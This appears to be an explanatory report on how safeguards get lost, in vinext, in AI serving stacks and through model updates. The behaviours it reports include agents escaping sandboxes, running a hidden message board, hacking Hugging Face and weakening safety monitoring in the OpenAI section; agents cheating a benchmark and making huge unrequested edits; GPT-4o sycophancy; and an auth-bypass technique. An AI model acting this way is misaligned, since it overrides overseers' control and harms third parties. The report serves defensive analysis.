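Many sites put their login check in middleware, which is code that runs before the framework answers a request. In Next.js, middleware runs for every address unless the programmer limits it. vinext skipped it for every address beginning with `/api`, where programs usually fetch data. A site could therefore redirect a logged-out visitor from `/dashboard` to the login page but still give that visitor private data from `/api/user/private-data`. Programmers who followed the Next.js documentation would have expected the check to run on both addresses.

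vinext's *Agent Guidelines*, Cloudflare's instructions to AI agents working on the project, describe another case. If a site's middleware file is invalid, Next.js stops with an error. vinext carried on without the middleware, so a mistake in that file could silently turn off the login check. Next.js has a test for exactly this, but nobody had copied it.

As with Ubuntu's Rust commands, nobody removed these three safeguards from vinext, because it never had them. A site that switched to vinext from Next.js still suffered a safety regression.

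### New mistakes

Other flaws in vinext came from its own design. A server handles many requests at once and has to keep each visitor's details separate. vinext used a feature of the programming language's runtime to do this, but called a function that doesn't exist on Cloudflare's own servers. When the call failed, vinext stored the details in one object shared by all requests. If Alice's request paused to wait for data, Bob's could overwrite the object, and Alice's would then continue with Bob's login. The tests didn't reveal this flaw because they sent only one request at a time.

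Another flaw let visitors past the login check by disguising an address. Web addresses can contain codes for characters: `%61` means "a", and `%25` means the percent sign itself. Someone who wanted the protected page `/admin` could ask for `/%2561dmin`:

1. vinext decoded the address once, which gave `/%61dmin`.
2. The middleware compared this with `/admin`, found no match, and didn't ask for a login.
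3. vinext decoded the address again, which gave `/admin`, and sent the page.

The download service would have had the same fault if it had checked paths too early. Next.js avoids it by decoding each address once and using the result everywhere. It seems fairer to count this flaw as a new mistake than as a lost safeguard, because the Next.js developers may not have chosen that design for safety.

### How far to trust the counts

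Pedhapati and Jaiswal, of the security company Hacktron, described vinext's likely weak points to their company's AI scanner and ran it overnight. It reported 45 problems. After dropping false alarms and many minor issues, they confirmed 24 by hand and rated four of them critical. All four involve one visitor's data leaking into another's request, so the worst findings were new mistakes.

Vercel, the company behind Next.js, also examined vinext. Its chief executive, posting as rauchg, announced seven vulnerabilities, two of them critical. These overlap with Hacktron's 24, so the combined total is less than 31. Many of the 24 also share a cause.

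Both companies had reasons to publicise the flaws. Vercel competes with Cloudflare. Hacktron sells this kind of scan and had earned $170,000 from Vercel for reporting ways around a firewall. But Cloudflare doesn't dispute that the flaws were real. In an interview on Cloudflare TV on 27 February, Faulkner said people had already reported vulnerabilities and the team had fixed some. Faulkner recommended OpenNext, an older Cloudflare project, to anyone worried about running a production site.

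Nobody has published a breakdown of the flaws into lost safeguards and new mistakes, so the share of each is unknown.

### Cloudflare's explanation

Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard* reports that Cloudflare's chief technology officer, Dane Knecht, said the AI had reproduced vulnerabilities that Next.js once had: "It made the same mistakes that they made." Spolsky predicted that human programmers who start again from nothing would do the same. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, gives the example of `url-parse`, a simpler, human-written replacement for older programs that read web addresses. It received six CVE numbers in under two years for edge cases that the older programs already handled.

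Knecht thinks vinext would have been much more secure if the AI had also been told to review every past CVE in Next.js and make sure that vinext wasn't vulnerable. Once the team pointed the AI to those records, it found and fixed the problems immediately. Such a review would be an easy precaution for any rewrite, though it might not have found the missing cache rule, since nobody has linked that rule to a CVE.

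Cloudflare's later, stricter instructions require an agent to search Next.js's tests before adding a feature or fixing a bug, and to read the source code to confirm how Next.js behaves before fixing anything. According to the instructions, the team had "repeatedly shipped fixes that diverged from Next.js" because agents skipped this step. An agent that read the caching code would have a good chance of noticing the rule about logins.

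A copy of vinext's introduction for users is less cautious. It says the project intentionally doesn't support edge cases that depend on undocumented Vercel behaviour. This is a reasonable limit on the work, but read literally it would exclude the cache rule. A team also can't make a deliberate decision about a safeguard it doesn't know about. According to Pedhapati and Jaiswal, Cloudflare did fix the flaws that Hacktron reported.

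The rewrite also avoided some of the original's flaws. In May 2026, Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* listed 12 new security advisories affecting Next.js or React, the library underneath it. Three described ways to bypass Next.js's middleware. Cloudflare says that none affected the latest vinext, partly because it had never copied some of the features involved. Vinext had begun as an experiment, but by July, when ITWriting's *Cloudflare’s vinext project reaches beta 1* reported its first beta release, Cloudflare evidently meant people to use it as a product.

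### A benchmark made from old vulnerabilities

vinext is a single project. For a broader test, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark called SusVibes from 186 vulnerabilities that people had written into public Python projects and later fixed. They made each task roughly as follows:

1. Find a change that fixed a vulnerability and added tests for it.
2. Go back to the version just before the fix and delete the vulnerable feature.
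3. Have an AI write a request for the missing feature that doesn't mention the danger.
4. Give an agent the request and the rest of the project, and let it build the feature.
5. Run the project's functional tests, then the security tests that came with the fix. The agent never gets to read the security tests.

SWE-agent running Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the most working code. Of its solutions, 57% worked, but only 11.8% both worked and were secure. About four in five of the working solutions therefore contained the old flaw or something close to it, even though the agents had received a general reminder to think about security.

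In one task, the agent had to write a password check for Django, a web framework. Some accounts have no usable password, and the fixed version of Django runs the password calculation for them anyway. The agent's version skipped the calculation and answered immediately. It still made the right decision about whom to let in, but an attacker could time the answers to find out which usernames existed, because the site took longer to reject a name that didn't exist. This safeguard looks like wasted work, and ordinary functional tests would still pass without it.

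More specific warnings helped a little. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent which type of weakness to avoid, the secure share rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the agent had to pick the likely weaknesses itself from a list, the share rose to 14.5%, but fewer of its solutions worked.

### Newer models

Ilya Kabanov, who runs a company called The Weather Report, repeated the test on four models from 2026. Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding software flaws, commissioned the work but says it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*). Kabanov used an earlier version of SusVibes with 200 tasks, so his results aren't exactly comparable with those for the 186 tasks.

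In Checkmarx's *Zombie CVEs*, its summary of the study, the new models produced working code in 83–95% of the tasks, and code that was working and secure in 24–36%. Kabanov then tried several ways of improving the second figure:

- A one-line reminder to follow good security practice added between 1 and 8 percentage points.
- Telling the model to reason as hard as it could added nothing in a small test, and halved the number of working solutions.
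- Making the model write a threat model first, which is a list of what an attacker might try, raised the share to 43–49%.
- Adding a security review after the coding raised it to 47–56%.

According to Checkmarx, the last two roughly doubled the cost or raised it a little more, while Lagonsin says the extra checks cost four to five times as much as writing the code alone. Either cost could be worth paying for code that handles logins or strangers' files. But even with both steps, about half the tasks ended without a secure solution. In some failures, the model named the right defence in its threat model but left it out of the code.

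Endor Labs, another security vendor, keeps a public leaderboard of SusVibes results. Compagna (2026) reports in *Recall, not reasoning* that the company lowered some scores after finding that agents had copied known fixes. The security score for Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, fell from 23.5% to 14.5%. These corrections may partly explain why Kabanov's figures are higher than the leaderboard's. Hyrax (2026) gives a June score for a newer model, Claude Fable 5.

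| Test | Model | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent | 57% | 11.8% |
| Kabanov's repeat | four models from 2026 | 83–95% | 24–36% |
| Endor Labs, June 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Cursor (highest score) | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| Endor Labs, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 in Cursor | 75.4% | 20.7% |
| Endor Labs, June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 59.8% | 19.0% |

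The chance that a working AI-written solution is secure has gone up. In the earlier study, Claude 4 Sonnet running in Claude Code produced working code in 44% of the 200 tasks and secure working code in 6%, so about one working solution in seven was secure. For Kabanov's models, the figure is between a quarter and about a third. Checkmarx concludes that AI's output is getting less safe, and in one sense it is, because more of the insecure code now works, and people are more likely to use code that works.

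### What the scores leave out

Zhao and colleagues chose features that a programmer had already built with a vulnerability, so the low scores don't mean that two-thirds of all AI-written code is dangerous. As Checkmarx acknowledges, the natural way to write these features introduces the flaw, and the rate is probably lower for everyday code.

The choice of tasks also means that SusVibes can't show that AI is worse than people. Every task began with a mistake by the original programmers, so they would have scored zero. The results do show that a model starting from a description tends to make the same mistake again, even though someone published the fix years ago. A team that rewrites a program without looking at its history is in the same situation.

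The benchmark also forbids agents from looking at that history. An earlier article, *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026), reports that one agent looked up the original fix in the project's change history in 163 of 200 tasks, despite instructions not to. In June the most common form of cheating was reproducing a fix from memory, sometimes with the original programmer's comments. It is fair to lower a benchmark score for either, but in a real rewrite a team should want the agent to find the old fix and copy it. The corrected scores may therefore underestimate agents that have access to the old code. They are more relevant to rewrites where the team has lost the history or never had it.

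### Ten rounds of improvements

A model that edits existing code can delete a safeguard even though, unlike the agents in SusVibes, it has the old code in front of it. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had AI models revise programs ten times in a row, with requests such as improving performance or adding functions. In 43.7% of the 96 runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the final program had more vulnerabilities than the first. When the instructions explicitly asked for better security, the figure was still 28.6%.

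Many teams use a static scanner, which searches code for known dangerous patterns without running it. Chen and colleagues tried rejecting any revision in which the scanner found a new problem. The AI weakened or removed a defence without the scanner detecting it in 12.5% of runs with no protection and in 20.8% of runs with the scanner.

The scanner probably didn't help because deleting a check often leaves no dangerous pattern to find. It is less clear why the scanner would make things worse. Perhaps a model whose revisions keep getting rejected eventually deletes some code, and the result passes the scan. The rise could also be due to chance, since even if each figure came from 96 runs, it would be an increase from only 12 runs to 20.

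The rate fell to 2.1% when Chen and colleagues identified defensive code, such as functions that validate input or check permissions, and rejected any revision that removed it. That drop is too large to dismiss as chance, but the system also ran functional tests and limited the size of each revision, so protecting the defensive code may not explain the whole drop. An AI reviewer judged which defences had been removed, and it could have made mistakes.

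GPT-4o was already an old model when the study came out in March 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the models companies now use. Newer models may well delete fewer defences. But the scanner can miss a deleted defence whichever model rewrote the code, so passing a scan is still weak evidence that a safeguard remains.

### Edits that nobody asked for

One of the edits that undid Safari's fix was unrelated to the stated purpose of its commit. AI agents make unrelated changes too. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to remove three lines of unused code. The agent changed 16,881 lines in 89 files, about eight times as many lines as the Safari commit.

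Such extremes don't seem typical. Tian and colleagues compared 3,691 patches by AI agents with patches people wrote for the same problems in Java programs. The agents mixed refactoring into 21.43% of their patches, and people into 36.72% of theirs. People also refactored more in each patch.

An AI judged that between 50% and 71% of the agents' patches contained at least one unnecessary or unsafe refactoring. These percentages must cover only patches that contained some refactoring, since most had none. "Unsafe" here mostly means likely to break the program. Tian and colleagues checked whether the patched programs compiled and passed their functional tests, but did not check whether they had lost any safeguards. Most of the agents' models also date from 2024 or early 2025.

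The study is therefore evidence against the idea that AI tidies code more recklessly than people do. It can't show whether AI causes fewer safety regressions overall, because agents can make far more changes in a day than a person can. Unrequested changes can also affect safeguards outside the program. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out routine instructions.

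### Using AI to find what is missing

AI is also good at finding lost safeguards, often much faster than people can. Hacktron's scanner found the flaws in vinext in one night, while Canonical's audit of the Rust commands took far longer.

But AI agents had already reviewed vinext's code before its release. They may have missed so much because Faulkner relied mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to write the code and do much of the other work. Pedhapati and Jaiswal say that Opus 4.6 "missed a lot" when they compared several models on finding flaws, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro caught everything the others did. They give no figures, so this is weak evidence for preferring one model, but using a different model for the review is an easy precaution.

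The instructions probably mattered more. Hacktron told its scanner where an attacker would look, and Knecht's team told the AI to check a list of past vulnerabilities. A reviewer given only the new code and a general request to look for problems can easily fail to notice that a rule is missing. Someone also has to sort the results, which Pedhapati and Jaiswal found harder than finding the flaws because the scanner often misjudged how serious they were.

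Cloudflare accepts changes quickly and repairs them later. Faulkner told Forrester that the team was "biasing toward merging" and trusted the community to come up with fixes. Easier repairs make this more sensible than it used to be, provided somebody notices the problem. vinext was famous within days, and a rival and a security company both looked for its flaws. A company that uses AI to rewrite its internal payroll system can't expect that kind of attention.

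## How have AI companies lost safeguards in the software around their models?

The behaviour of a chatbot depends on more than its model, the trained program that predicts text. A typical product answers a question in about five steps:

1. The serving code, which runs the model on the company's computers, adds a system prompt to the question. This is a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see.
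2. A filter checks whether the request is dangerous.
3. The model works out which words could come next, and sampling code picks one. They repeat this until the answer is complete.
4. A second filter may check the answer.
5. A monitor looks through what the model did and alerts staff to anything suspicious.

A company can change any of this software while the model stays exactly the same. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, that a new system prompt can change an AI's behaviour quickly without a full update. Testing the model alone therefore can't show that the product is still safe. (Changing the model can cause trouble too, as when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o too eager to please in 2025.)

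Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI have each published an account of a failure in the software around a model. The companies had reputations to protect, but they are the only source for most of the technical detail.

### Anthropic's missing words

Anthropic's model Claude writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the sampling code picks one at random, weighted by probability. To avoid nonsense, the code considers only the most likely tokens, usually those that together make up 99% or 99.9% of the probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the code should always pick the most likely token.

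According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, engineers found in December 2024 that the code sometimes dropped the most likely word at temperature zero. This happened only on TPUs, one of three kinds of chip that run Claude. The engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to rounding. Claude calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chip, sped up some steps by using more precise 32-bit numbers.

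In a simplified example, the most likely word has a probability of 0.4130, and one step records that as the highest value. Another step uses the same probability rounded to 16 bits, which is about 0.4121. If that step keeps only words with a probability of at least 0.4130, it discards the most likely word.

On 25 or 26 August 2025 (the postmortem gives both dates), Anthropic released a rewrite of the sampling code that fixed the rounding. The engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the problem that made it necessary, but the workaround had also been hiding a second fault.

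To save time, the code used an approximate method to find the most likely words. It was supposed to be inexact only about the least likely ones, which hardly matter. But with certain model configurations, when the chips processed certain numbers of requests together, the method could return completely wrong results and leave out the most likely word.

This was a masked hazard, like the software fault that the Therac-20's fuses kept from causing harm. The engineers had followed Chesterton's principle better than the developers in most of the earlier cases, since they knew why the workaround was there and had found the fault that made it necessary. They didn't know that the workaround had come to serve a second purpose. Nobody had intended that purpose, so no comment in the code could have explained it.

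Anthropic reported worse answers but no dangerous ones, so this was a loss of quality and not a safety regression. The case still matters for safety because the same sampling code selects the words in Claude's refusals. A fault that drops the most likely word could in principle drop the first word of a refusal.

### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed it

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations before a release, has engineers try the new version, and gives it to a small group of users first. None of these checks caught the fault. Claude often recovers from a single bad word, so its final answer could still score well. The scores also varied too much from run to run to reveal a small decline.

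The fault was also hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, so the engineers couldn't look at many of the failures.

Two other faults appeared in the same month. One sent some requests to the wrong servers. At its worst, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The other occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Users had been complaining since early August, before the sampling rewrite, so a new increase in complaints wasn't clear evidence that the rewrite was at fault.

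Anthropic withdrew the new code from Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and from Claude Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems with Opus 3 too. It then switched to an exact method of finding the most likely words, which it had discovered was no longer much slower. This was better than restoring the workaround, which would have hidden the fault again.

### Grok's old instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, can reply publicly to posts that mention it on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, it praised Adolf Hitler, repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories and called itself "MechaHitler". Users had not asked for some of this content, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

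xAI published an explanation that weekend, which the page *Groks instructies* reproduces. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI had updated some code that prepares posts before Grok sees them. The update unexpectedly added a set of old, retired instructions to Grok's prompt. xAI turned off the public bot at about 3:13 the next afternoon, a little over 16 hours later.

xAI ran experiments, including removing parts of the prompt to see what changed, and identified three instructions as the cause. Grok had been told to speak bluntly without worrying about offending people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. If a conversation already contained hate speech, Grok continued in the same style. xAI says the instructions led Grok to "ignore its core values in certain circumstances". If this account is right, the prompt overrode safeguards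 that the model still had from its training.

The closest earlier case is Knight Capital, where a change switched on old code that nobody had deleted. xAI doesn't say why it had retired the instructions. If it retired them because they produced bad answers, the update undid a fix; otherwise, the instructions were a masked hazard.

xAI also describes its usual tests. It evaluates a new model by itself, then connects the model to the public bot and tests the two together, including the system prompt. It doesn't say whether the July update went through any of these tests. A routine built around new models could easily overlook an update that left the model alone.

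xAI's earlier precautions may have had a similar gap. In May 2025, after someone changed Grok's prompt without permission, xAI promised to stop employees from modifying it without a review (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The July instructions came through a code update, which a rule about prompt edits might not have covered. xAI had also promised to publish Grok's prompts, but a published prompt wouldn't necessarily show text that other code adds later.

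xAI then deleted the instructions and retested Grok on the conversations that had triggered the incident. It also says it "refactored the entire system". This may have been sensible, but such a large refactor also risks losing safeguards.

### Doubts about xAI's account

xAI's explanation leaves out a deliberate change. According to Czopek, over the 4 July weekend the company told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, describes strongly partisan answers that came before the worst posts. Whatever the old instructions did, some of the shift in Grok's answers was probably intentional.

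Critics also doubted that a few sentences could change a chatbot so much. thezvi was confident that adding the "politically incorrect" line to rival chatbots' prompts would not have had the same effect, and suspected that xAI had retrained the model. But thezvi wrote before xAI's explanation, so didn't know about the old instructions to match a post's tone. maxread, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, thought a badly worded prompt and new training data had probably both contributed.

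Musk seemed to blame the model too. In a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he said he had spent hours on the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". xAI said in its statement that the cause was independent of the model.

Some evidence supports xAI's version. The company says no other service using Grok was affected, and thezvi had heard that Grok behaved normally in private chats. If the same model ran the public bot and the private chats, its training alone can't explain the public bot's behavior. However, maxread mentions a theory that the public bot was already running the newer Grok 4.

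Tests of Grok by the *New York Times* show that prompts can strongly affect a model's answers, but only within limits. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the test questions, mostly through simple changes to the prompt. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

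Most likely, the old instructions triggered the posts and Grok's training had made it capable of writing them. The evidence that the instructions triggered them comes almost entirely from xAI. The company doesn't seem to have regarded the "politically incorrect" line as the main cause. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's view* reports that xAI removed the line from Grok 3's prompt after the posts, but MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found much the same wording in Grok 4's prompt.

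### OpenAI's unprotected tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and intended to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

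OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company had not extended the safeguards on its released models to all of its internal evaluations. Several were missing or weaker:

| Safeguard | Where OpenAI already used it | In the July tests |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that block dangerous hacking requests | released products | off |
| Detailed system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) | released products | simpler research versions |
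| A second model that reviews risky actions | its coding product, Codex | absent |
| Monitoring of the model's written reasoning | many training runs and most internal coding | absent |

OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the filters. It wanted to know the most its models could do, and a filter that blocked hacking would have hidden this. But that reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because a monitor can read an agent's reasoning without making the agent worse at the test. OpenAI says its monitoring had focused more on coding than on research.

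This was therefore mainly a failure to extend a safeguard to a new setting, not a removal, much like the mobile app that lacked the download website's check.

### The warnings before the breach

The agents were also supposed to work separately, but they had been leaving each other messages since May in an internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI had several chances to act:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
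- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the message board. The staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.
- On 4 July, heavy use by the agents made the service crash. The next day, responders found that someone had taken control of it.
- On 6 July, OpenAI brought a rebuilt version of the service online, and hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

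They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

The rebuild closed the security holes the responders knew about and accidentally wiped the message board. But the response's leaders didn't know the board existed or understand how important the agents' communication was, so they had no reason to ask whether the agents could start another one. In software security terms, the new board was a variant that got past an incomplete fix.

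People at OpenAI had seen the most important warning sign twice before the rebuild, but the information didn't reach the people who decided to restart the tests. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated. They identified 1,200 agents that had used the message board and about 700 that went on to take part in the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). But OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the account of what staff knew in May and June comes from OpenAI alone.

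### Would the missing safeguards have worked?

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model would attack systems outside its task. OpenAI found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the system prompt and harness from a released product. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

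Both figures suggest that the missing safeguards mattered a great deal, but the figures may be too favourable. The technical report calls the first result preliminary and states only that a drop of that size "can" happen. The report is also inconsistent about which product's setup OpenAI tested, naming ChatGPT in one place and Codex in another.

Even a hundredfold reduction might not have been enough. If it had applied equally to the 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would have remained, and because they shared their discoveries, one agent's success could have helped the rest. But with so few agents willing to break the rules, the message board might never have grown large enough to matter.

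The estimate for monitoring describes OpenAI's system in August, after the company had used what it learned from the July incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI let the evaluation continue after getting one on 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

OpenAI now monitors the reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The 30-minute rule may be the more important of these two changes, since it makes stopping the default when nobody is sure what an alert means. OpenAI later introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe.

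### Gaps between settings

A model can have a safeguard in one place and lack it in another without anyone having decided to leave it out. Companies design many safeguards to stop customers from misusing released products. Internal tests have no customers, so people can easily assume that those safeguards aren't needed there, which is dangerous when the model itself might do something harmful.

OpenAI relied on its sandbox to replace the missing safeguards, much as AECL had relied on software in the Therac-25. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents found flaws that nobody had known about, and there was little else to stop them.

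Safeguards can also differ between versions of the same product. Anthropic's sampling fault affected only its own service, so anyone who tested Claude through Amazon or Google would have missed it. Someone testing Grok in private chats would have learned little about the public bot. A company therefore has to check a safeguard everywhere the model runs, including places that customers never see.

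These checks are becoming more urgent because AI agents can find a gap much faster than people usually do. The loss of a protection in OpenSSH went unnoticed for more than three years after the affected version was released, but OpenAI's agents got past the protections on the rebuilt service in about two days. According to OpenAI's technical report, security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks.

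## Can a safeguard learned by a model be lost when the model is updated?

Further training can weaken a model's safeguards even if nobody means to change them, and this kind of loss is harder to trace than one in the surrounding software. Engineers could eventually find the code responsible when Anthropic's workaround disappeared or Grok's old instructions came back, but a learned refusal doesn't exist as lines of code that someone could delete.

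A model calculates every answer using a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers teach it to refuse dangerous requests by showing it examples and adjusting the weights until a refusal becomes the likely response. Refusals depend on a great many weights, which also help the model with grammar, arithmetic and other tasks. After an update, an engineer can list every weight that changed, but the list may contain billions of tiny changes and doesn't show which ones affected refusals. To find out whether the safeguard survived, someone has to send the model dangerous requests and read its answers.

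### How harmless training weakens refusals

Companies often adapt a finished model by training it further on examples of their own, which is called fine-tuning. Suppose a company wants a better maths tutor:

1. It collects several thousand maths problems with worked answers.
2. The training program gives the model a problem and measures how far its answer is from the worked one.
3. The program adjusts the weights so that the worked answer becomes more likely, then moves on to the next problem.
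4. The company tries the model on new maths problems, sees that it has improved, and releases it.

None of these steps involves a refusal. If an adjustment helps with maths but makes refusals less likely, the program keeps it, because no example in the collection calls for a refusal. Every example also shows the model doing what the user asked, which may teach it to comply more readily in general. The model still passes the functional test in step 4.

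The first clear demonstration was *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which tested Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Harmful training data weakened the models' safeguards most, but common, harmless datasets weakened them too. Customers often fine-tune a model after its developer has finished testing it, so the developer's safety results describe a different model from the one the customer uses.

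Newer models have the same problem. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on a collection of school maths problems called GSM8K. Both became substantially less safe, though fine-tuning on harmful data reduced safety more. These models are small, with about 2 billion and 8 billion weights, so the result doesn't show how much safety the largest commercial models would lose.

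*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers many more models, 138 in all, with up to 32 billion weights. Only some had lost refusals through harmless fine-tuning. The researchers used a probe, a simple formula that predicts from a model's internal activity whether the request it is processing is harmful. The probe still worked in all 138. The models that refused less often had therefore kept the information that a request was harmful, but it was less likely to lead to a refusal. Earlier researchers had found the same in models that process audio, but claimed that fine-tuning a text model erases both the information and the refusal.

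The probe's success limits what inspecting a model's internals can prove. A team that checked only whether its model still recognised harmful requests would have approved all 138. But the finding is encouraging for repairs, since restoring a link between recognition and refusal may be easier than teaching a model from scratch what is dangerous. A company might also use the probe as a separate alarm.

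Some researchers have tried to protect refusals during fine-tuning. One group found that the internal pattern associated with refusing drifts as a model trains repeatedly on harmless data, so they restricted that drift. *RefusalGuard* tests a related method that tries to preserve the internal structure behind refusals. When models were fine-tuned on GSM8K, this method kept much more of their safety than ordinary fine-tuning did.

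This protection may make a model less accurate. In a separate test with harmful training data, a Qwen model with the protection got 63.5% of GSM8K problems right, compared with 72.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. A company fine-tuning a model to improve its maths therefore has a reason to leave the protection off.

### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI weakened a learned safeguard in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. An update to its GPT-4o model, released on 24 and 25 April, made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour could be a safety problem, for example for users' mental health.

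OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

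A signal can lose its effect without changing if its share of the total score shrinks. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. (These numbers are invented; OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.) If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.4 points to 6.6. If it counts for only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

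OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to relying too much on short-term feedback. Its second account adds that the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks each may have contributed to the problem once they were combined. Safari's developers lost their fix in a similar way, through two edits, the first of which was harmless alone.

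Before OpenAI released the update, its automatic tests generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. But the trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the training had just begun to use as a reward signal. A model that had learned to win approval was therefore likely to do well in the trial.

The safety tests that could block a release mostly dealt with malicious users, but flattery can also affect users who mean no harm. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to good quantitative results and later called this "the wrong call".

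By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A company can roll back a model fairly easily if it has kept the old weights. But engineers can't remove one bad change from a finished model as they might from code, so the rollback also removed any improvements from the update. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.

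The problem came to light within days because flattery, unlike a missing refusal, shows up in ordinary conversations.

### What developers measure themselves

AI companies publish safety results in documents called model cards or system cards, some of which compare a new model with its predecessor. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports that the new model broke Google's content rules more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash in automatic tests. The violation rate for text was 4.1 percentage points higher in the April preview and 8.7 points higher in the version for general release. For requests that included images, the increases were 9.6 and 12.9 points.

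Google gives the increases but not the rates, so a rise of 8.7 points could mean going from 1% to 9.7% or from 40% to 48.7%. Google's staff reviewed the violations and judged that the overwhelming majority were either false alarms or "not egregious", mostly sexually suggestive or hateful material for creative work such as historical fiction. Evaluators from outside the development team, using prompts the team hadn't seen, found the two models similarly safe. The loss may therefore be small, but readers can't check this from the published figures.

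More recent cards also report mixed results. The table uses Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* and *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| New model | Compared with | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | text violations down 8.14 points | slightly more unjustified refusals |
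| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | text violations down 1.35 points | slightly worse tone |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 | unjustified refusals down from 0.01% to 0% | harmless responses down from 96.94% to 94.67% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5 | long conversations about biological weapons | long conversations about surveillance and influence operations |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | most safety tests | reasoning harder to monitor |

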